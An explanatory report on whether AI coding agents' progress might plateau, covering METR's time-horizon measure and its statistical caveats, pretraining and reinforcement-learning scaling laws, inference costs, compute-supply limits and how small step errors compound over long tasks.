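# Why AI coding progress might plateau: diminishing returns, reliability on long tasks and limits of training data

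## What a plateau in AI coding would be and how progress is measured

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly reading files, writing code, running it and checking the result. A plateau in AI coding would be a lasting slowdown in these agents' improvement, or a complete stop. It could happen because each further gain requires more computing power than the last, because small errors compound over long tasks, or because developers run short of human-written code and of practice tasks that a program can grade. It is hard to tell whether any of this has begun, partly because people use "plateau" to mean different things and the best-known measure of progress is least precise at the end of its scale where the newest models fall.

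For example, suppose a customer reports that a web shop charges tax twice on some orders. The agent searches the project for the code that computes tax, opens the relevant files and makes an edit. It then runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software does what it should. If a test fails, the error message is added to the model's input and the model tries something else. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, carries out the commands and returns their output. A repair may take a few steps if it is easy or hundreds if it is large.

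Developers train the model itself in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. After each prediction, the training program checks which token came next and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. Over a huge number of adjustments, the model learns the grammar of programming languages, the conventions of common software libraries and a great deal of general knowledge. It learns to continue text as people would have, including their bugs, but gets no practice at completing tasks.

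In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model toward those that scored well. This suits code because a program can often compute the score, for instance by checking whether the tests pass. Researchers call such a score a verifiable reward. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that there may not have been the same speed-up in work whose correctness is harder to check. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review.

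### Four things that people call a plateau

The mildest form of plateau is slower growth, where capability keeps rising but each step takes longer. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer 12 hours, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. It would reach tasks that take a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in a little over two years. If each doubling took a year instead, reaching them would take more than seven years. Someone looking at a single year's new models might not notice the difference, but the practical consequences of that capability would arrive about five years later.

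With a hard ceiling on reliability, by contrast, agents might keep learning to do harder tasks while still failing a fixed share of easy ones. The evaluation nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has seen a hint of this pattern. In a March 2026 technical note, it observed that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and it tried a version of its statistical model in which the success rate can never exceed 99.5%. METR took inspiration for that figure from research on human reliability, which found that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If such a cap were real and permanent, agents could not complete even the shortest tasks 99.9% of the time, however much they improved at long ones. METR presents the cap as a modelling option and offers no evidence that it is permanent.

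A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, so its scores flatten near the maximum once models solve nearly all of them, even if the models keep improving. Researchers call this saturation. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to the end of February, already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

Last, productivity can stay flat while capability rises. The length of tasks that models could finish had been growing for years by early 2025, yet a controlled trial that METR ran then found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR later reported that newer models probably do speed such developers up, but by then the trial had become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or withheld the work on which they expected AI to help most. A company that looked only at its engineers'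 output in early 2025 might have wrongly concluded that the technology had stalled.

In this report, a plateau means slower growth or a ceiling on reliability. Solved benchmarks and flat productivity are not enough to establish one, because a solved benchmark can no longer measure improvement, and productivity depends as much on how people work with the tools as on the tools.

Even a slowdown is hard to establish. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. AI capability has no such scale. A model that goes from 98% to 99% on a test has gained one point but also halved its errors, so its progress can look small or large depending on the measure. Anyone who says progress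 has slowed therefore needs to specify the scale. For coding, the usual choice is METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR devised it to get around benchmark saturation. Ordinary benchmarks each cover a narrow band of difficulty, and as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explained in 2025, nobody can draw one long trend through tests whose scores are not comparable. Human working time puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. METR also chose length because, according to the 2025 study that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, agents often seem to have the skills and knowledge for the single steps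 of a job but struggle to string many steps together.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people to complete. Its early 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families. Of these, 66 are single-step tasks that take a person seconds, 157 come from HCAST, a broader collection of software tasks, and five are open-ended AI research problems from RE-Bench, on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR recruits software engineers to attempt the tasks against the clock. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow engineer affects less than an ordinary average. If a task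 has no valid timing, an expert estimates its length.

Next, each model attempts the same tasks on its own, usually eight times each, and the scoring program records each attempt as a pass or a fail. The time the model takes is not counted. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, and an agent may need far more or far less time to do them.

Last comes the curve. Models pass nearly all very short tasks and fail more often as tasks lengthen. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis, so that going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten to twenty. METR sets out the formula, which simplifies to

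$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task of length t. Two numbers describe each model. The first, h, is the task length at which the probability is exactly one half. The second, β, is the slope, which governs how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the pair that makes the observed passes and fails most probable. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the size of its family, so that twenty near-copies of one task do not dominate. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

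$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a convenient example because METR has analyzed its result in detail. At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the slope has no effect and the 50% horizon is h, which METR puts at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals one quarter. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. With that slope the formula gives 719 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes.

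So the same model has a horizon of half a day or of little more than an hour, depending on the required success rate, and a figure in hours means little without that rate. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only about a third, so the curve predicts 60% success on six-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour ones. The wide gap between the two horizons is related to how errors accumulate over long tasks.

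### The trend so far

The horizons of the leading models have risen exponentially with release date. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's estimates: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later.

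The March 2025 study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026 with more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, found about the same rate over the whole period, a doubling every 196 days. The horizon doubled faster among recent models, every 131 days for those since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161) and every 89 days for those since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months. The update added tasks far longer than any in the original suite, as Newsroom America reported, and some that require judgment, on which models did much worse.

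A doubling time of D months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/D) in a year. For 3.6 months that is 2^3.33, or about 10.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 study, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

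The figures cover different tasks and periods, so the last two rows should not be read as a slowdown. The choice of tasks alone can change the rate considerably. For models since 2023, the older suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, while Time Horizon 1.1 gave 131. METR traced the change to shifts in individual estimates. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the line between them. Nothing in the table looks like a plateau, since every recent estimate shows much faster growth than the seven-month doubling time with which the series began.

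Until March 2026, METR's fitting program contained a penalty term that made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon for strong models. Removing the term lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Time Horizon 1.1's published doubling times predate this correction, but the effect on the trend is small, because a 20% drop is only about a third of one doubling and the trend had covered more than six doublings since GPT-4. The error matters more for individual horizons published before the correction, and anyone quoting one should use the corrected value.

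### How far the measure can carry an argument

The human task times are the weakest part of the method, and they get less reliable as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, count 29% of the 228 tasks as lacking valid human timings. Among the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and the rest have estimated times. According to METR's analysis, 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. The most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the tasks that look longest are probably somewhat shorter than their labels, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's correction for this lowered those horizons by about 30%, though the true correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

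Other errors make the horizons too short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation with failed human attempts included. Failures suggest that a task is harder than the successful times indicate, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin objects to the choice of human participants, whom he describes as a very small and biased sample drawn from the researchers' own peers. If they are unusually fast or slow, every horizon is off by the same factor.

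The choice of curve can also distort the measured horizons. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the whole curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by altering Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

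METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a few RE-Bench problems that reward optimisation, which the model is good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

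Saturation makes all of these problems worse. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains nothing longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest problems, so the suite did little to limit the estimate from above. As Lee points out, METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 hours to 66, a range of nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the November rate. One estimate that imprecise cannot show that the trend has sped up or slowed down. The November update addresses this with much longer tasks, but timing people on longer tasks is harder, so extending the suite's range tends to make its human timings less reliable.

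Nguyen and Fithian raise a subtler problem, related to Lewis's complaint about scales. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI directly from passes and fails, using item-response theory, a statistical method examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. Difficulty rose steadily with the time tasks take humans over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

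The easy stretch does not seem to explain the recent acceleration. On Lee's list, the leading horizon took 21 months to go from 4 minutes to 40, doubling about every six months. It then took 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours, doubling about every three and a half months, and all of that growth was on the harder tasks above the easy stretch. Correcting for difficulty would therefore make the recent acceleration look larger, though the data points are so few and noisy that this is only an indication.

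The measured growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons, because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts all the horizons but leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual engineers would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation he tried. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the measured growth would be too slow. The public data are not sufficient to test this. The doubling time over several models is therefore a better guide to whether progress is reaching a plateau than any one model's horizon, which deserves little weight.

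The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, also using item-response theory. Its units have no meaning outside the index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says that a rise of about five ECI points has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured.

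## Diminishing returns to training compute

The computing power (compute) that developers used for training grew exponentially, as time horizons did. Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Progress could slow because each further multiple of compute improves capability less than the last, or because developers can no longer afford to keep multiplying it. They use compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the finished model (inference). Returns diminish in all three, but at different rates.

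### The pretraining scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, training data and compute. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over a large sample. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

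$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

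Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget C has to choose between a larger model and more text. Spending everything on one leaves the other term large. The best split makes N grow as C to the power β/(α+β) and D as C to the power α/(α+β). Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss, L − E, follows

$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

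The original fit had α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, which makes the combined exponent about 0.155. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70. The first tenfold increase removes about 30% of the original reducible loss, the second 21%, and the third 15%. Halving the reducible loss takes nearly 90 times the compute.

In 2022 the formula was useful mainly for deciding how to split a compute budget between model size and training text. Earlier work had recommended putting most new compute into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times larger and used the same compute.

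The published numbers were wrong, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a figure and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The original team had averaged errors where it should have summed them, so its fitting program stopped too early, and rounding in the published exponents made the fit worse. The faulty formula implied an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The corrected formula, with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, gives about 20. It also implies that ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss instead of 30%, so the correction hardly changes how fast returns diminish.

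### Why loss does not determine coding ability

In the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.92, a fall of less than 3%. Even a fall this small can matter, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens in a program are easy to predict. Whether a repair works may depend on a few hard tokens, such as those that determine which function to change, and a model can get much better at predicting those while the average barely changes. Small gains in accuracy per step can also let a model complete much longer tasks, as the next section explains.

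OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of several generations of models on the company's internal codebase. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for the 2026 model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

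The plot in that post also shows that loss and coding ability are only loosely connected. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then dropped steeply. Yet METR's time horizon grew 45-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the loss was flat. Most of that gain must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. The flat stretch could be partly an artifact, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period and the test set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact, but thezvi doubts it. Google DeepMind researchers object more generally that a low perplexity score does not prove a model accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety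 Limits*.

No one knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code either, so the size of the 2026 improvement is hard to judge. If the irreducible loss were 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of the reducible loss, which would take about 20 times the compute at the 2022 exponents. If it were 0.7, the same fall would have removed 71% and taken about 3,000 times the compute. Those exponents come from other text, so these figures only illustrate how much the compute estimate depends on the irreducible loss. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the irreducible level, but expects each remaining reduction to bring a larger improvement in ability.

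Measures closer to programming show diminishing returns too. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated from scaling trends that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the share of generated programs that pass their tests from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would raise it to 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. The projection was right about the returns to compute alone, but it underestimated overall progress. Record pass rates were already higher than these figures when CSET published them, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

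When each equal step of improvement takes ten times the compute of the last, steady progress needs exponentially growing inputs. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that AI companies often plot performance against compute on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line looks healthy but means that each equal gain multiplies the compute required. Exponential progress in time horizons also needs exponentially growing inputs, unless the methods improve.

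### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no scaling law as well established as the one for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large attempt, with more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They trained mostly a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured how many of 1,000 unseen problems it solved. The results followed an S-shaped curve, which with symbols changed to avoid a clash is

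$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and b is the steepness of the curve. If b were 1, a model would have made half of the possible gain at C_mid, 91% of it at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times. In their longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

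The paper's best method had a ceiling of 61%, so more training of the same kind would have left more than a third of the problems unsolved. But the ceiling depended on the method and the model. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model had a higher ceiling still. Each ceiling applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, which the model practised on repeatedly. The ceilings therefore limit a given training recipe, and developers get past them by changing the recipe.

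A steadily rising training curve also does not show whether it is about to level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the early part of two training runs almost perfectly. When the researchers extended the runs to nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were less reliable than for mathematics because the scores fluctuated more.

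Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* makes the best-known case that returns to reinforcement learning compute are poor. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model, a type of model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering. The charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, is roughly consistent with that estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

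Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each major GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a jump through inference takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, Ord put the equivalent at a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

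One likely reason for diminishing returns is that reinforcement learning extracts little information from each calculation. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a model can learn up to 16 bits from each token early in pretraining, but only a few bits per token later. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit, and an agent may write many thousands of tokens before it receives that grade.

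Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the reliability of Ord's numbers. It points out that OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts, so the slope had to be estimated by eye from a few points. Training methods have also improved since. On comparable tests, the method of Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of an older standard method, though at much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. The 10,000-fold figure is best read as a rough description of 2024's methods on one kind of problem. Ord's general point, that further gains from this training require multiplying the compute, does not depend on the exact figure, and the S-curves of Khatri and colleagues support it.

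### Compute spent while answering

Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to use longer reasoning, so every answer takes more compute. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates the gains due to longer answers from the rest by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that Ord took to be its starting point. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher. Only 6 of those points remained when both models wrote equally long answers, and the other 28 came from answers up to 30 times as long. Across three benchmarks, longer answers accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain. The comparison covers one early pair of models, and none of the three benchmarks tests agents on software.

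Longer answers also have diminishing returns. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that scores in every group levelled off past some number of tokens. Newer models scored higher at any given length and could use more tokens before levelling off. Extra inference can partly replace training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,000. The paper reports this as a 25-fold difference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

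Agents that work for hours show a similar pattern. In *EdgeBench* (2026), which covers 134 tasks and about 38,000 hours of agents' work, average scores followed an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of working time. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, analysed 71 tasks from EdgeBench and a second benchmark, AutoLab. Between a checkpoint a third to two-fifths of the way through the run and the end, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, while the share of models that made any progress on a task during an interval fell from 83% to 48%. The average kept rising because a shrinking group of models was still finding improvements. Stopping runs that no longer seemed worth continuing would have saved about a third of the time and lowered the score by 2 to 3%.

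In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord worries that the cost of running agents makes METR's time-horizon trend misleading. He used a METR chart to work out what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, roughly what a human engineer costs. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 at the limit of its ability. If each new record horizon costs more per hour than the last, agents will be able to do long tasks well before it makes economic sense to use them. Ord calls the evidence moderate because the chart covers few models and relies on METR's estimates for some of OpenAI's prices.

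*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that part of the increase is harmless. A task that takes a person twice as long should take an agent about twice the compute, just as it earns the person twice the wage. Costs become a limit only when they rise as a fraction of what a human would charge. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came at a steady, low fraction, but it illustrated this with invented data. Ord uses real data on this fraction, but his figures compare short and long tasks for a few models and provide little evidence of how the fraction changes between model generations. A contributor to *the scaling sequence discussion thread with toby ord* adds that finishing a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much, in which case a rising hourly cost could still be worth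 paying.

The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year according to Epoch AI's rough estimate. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens to do the same, at about a third of the cost. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate for a different collection of tests is a factor of 73 a year, which shows how uncertain these rates are. Even at Epoch AI's slower rate, a job that costs $50,000 when agents first manage it would cost $2,000 or less two years later. So once agents have a new ability, high inference costs delay its use by a year or two.

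### Whether the recent speed is a one-time gain

Ord's analyses feed into a broader argument that the fast progress since 2024 cannot last. It runs as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training compute.
2. Developers could therefore multiply it many times over at little extra cost, and did.
3. This multiplication caused much of the recent acceleration.
4. Once reinforcement learning is a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total.
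5. Nothing else speeds up to take its place.
6. So progress will fall back toward its earlier rate.

There is good evidence that the share was small and grew quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent compute equal to 3.75% of pretraining on the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, its early reasoning model, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 had already caught up with pretraining. The effect on total cost is simple arithmetic:

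| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Effect on total training compute |
|---|---|
| from 1% to 10% | 1.09 times |
| from 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
| from 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times |

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added little to the total cost of training when reinforcement learning used far less compute than pre-training, but it becomes very expensive once the two use equal amounts. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase left.

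Reinforcement learning plausibly caused much of the acceleration, but this is harder to establish. OpenAI's flat pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is consistent with it, because horizons grew rapidly while pretraining contributed little. But longer answers and better training tasks also improved results in those years, and nobody outside the companies can separate the effects.

One version of the argument, from February 2026, predicted that progress would slow during 2026 and that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2027. The first part has not come true. METR's update of November 2026 still put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, close to what it was before the prediction. A doubling time fitted to many models changes slowly, so a slowdown that began in the autumn of 2026 might not show up yet. It is also too early to judge the prediction for 2027.

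The argument seems weakest in assuming that no other source of improvement would speed up. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply just as easy increases in reinforcement learning should have been running out. Pachocki attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on the same data and reported a loss of 0.819, so OpenAI is not the only company with a loss below GPT-4's. Growth in reinforcement learning may well have given a one-time gain, as the argument claims, but progress need not slow when that gain ends, because another source of improvement can take over, as appears to have happened in 2026. The new source also has diminishing returns, and depends even more on the supply of compute.

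### Whether compute can keep growing

The pause in pretraining growth was partly due to a shortage of chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late-2025 article in Transformer, reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Continuing the historical pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI had roughly 500,000 processors at the start of 2025, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a training run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and reinforcement learning offered gains for less compute. Josh You and other Epoch researchers expected growth in pretraining to resume with GPT-6, which fits the later fall in loss.

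Training compute could start growing again more easily than it could return to its old pace. To release a model with 100 times the compute of its predecessor every two years, a developer would have to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would still require nearly a fivefold expansion each year, and the next hundredfold step would take a year longer, even if every data centre opened on time.

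Better chips only partly offset the cost of growing compute. If a developer's compute must grow 3.3 times a year and chips deliver 40% more computation per dollar each year, spending must grow about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a budget of $1 billion becomes more than $70 billion in five years. Electricity is also a limit. Ord calculated that a millionfold increase over Grok 4's total training compute would take five years of the world's entire electricity production. No company plans such an increase, but the calculation shows why Ord expects that reinforcement learning alone won't produce another jump the size of a GPT generation unless it becomes much more efficient.

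### How much a compute slowdown would delay longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned these constraints into dates. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better methods. Better methods come from experiments, and experiments also use compute. If training and experiments grow at a common rate, then in the long run

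$$g_H = \gamma\,(1 + k)\,g_C$$

where g_H is the growth rate of the time horizon and g_C that of compute. The factor γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of effective compute, and k is the growth in methods that each unit of growth in experimental compute produces. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. At OpenAI the two grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so γ(1 + k) was close to 1.

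The result holds only if γ stays constant as models grow. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in their horizons, and 95% after a correction for how the developers balanced model size against data. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, which could mean that returns diminish faster for larger models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

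One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An agent that completes one-month tasks half of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an agent that completes them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

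In the model, compute limits the discovery of better methods, and researchers' labour never does. This rules out AI-driven research speeding up progress by itself, which a later section examines. The model's starting trend is also out of date. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year, while compute itself grew about 3.3-fold. The horizon therefore rose roughly with the square root of effective compute, so doubling the horizon took about four times as much effective compute. If that relationship still held, the tenfold yearly growth in the horizon that METR now measures would require effective compute to grow a hundredfold every year. More likely, each doubling began to require less effective compute when developers added reinforcement learning.

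METR's current, faster trend brings the milestones closer and shortens some of the delays. If it continues from Opus 4.6, the time horizon will reach a working month (167 hours) in the spring of 2027. If the growth rate halved in January 2027, that milestone would arrive less than three months later, and the working-year milestone would move from the spring of 2028 to the summer of 2029.

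## How small error rates compound over long tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, and this could hold back coding agents however much compute their developers use. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will get through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and through 500 steps less than 1% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible, though some researchers think compounding errors mean that agents will never be reliable on long tasks. Whether these errors cause a plateau depends on how low the error rate can go and how many mistakes an agent can repair.

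### One formula with two readings

Suppose that a task has n steps, that an agent carries out each one correctly with probability p (its step accuracy), and that a single error ruins the task. If success at one step has no bearing on success at the next, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,n}$$

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used this argument in 2023 against language models in general. He argued that because they write one token at a time, the chance that an answer is still correct shrinks exponentially with its length. For a coding agent, a step is more naturally a command or an edit than a token, since many different sequences of tokens can produce a working program.

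Setting pⁿ equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task that the agent can do at that rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When p is close to 1, this is roughly ln(1/s) divided by the error rate, 1 − p.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

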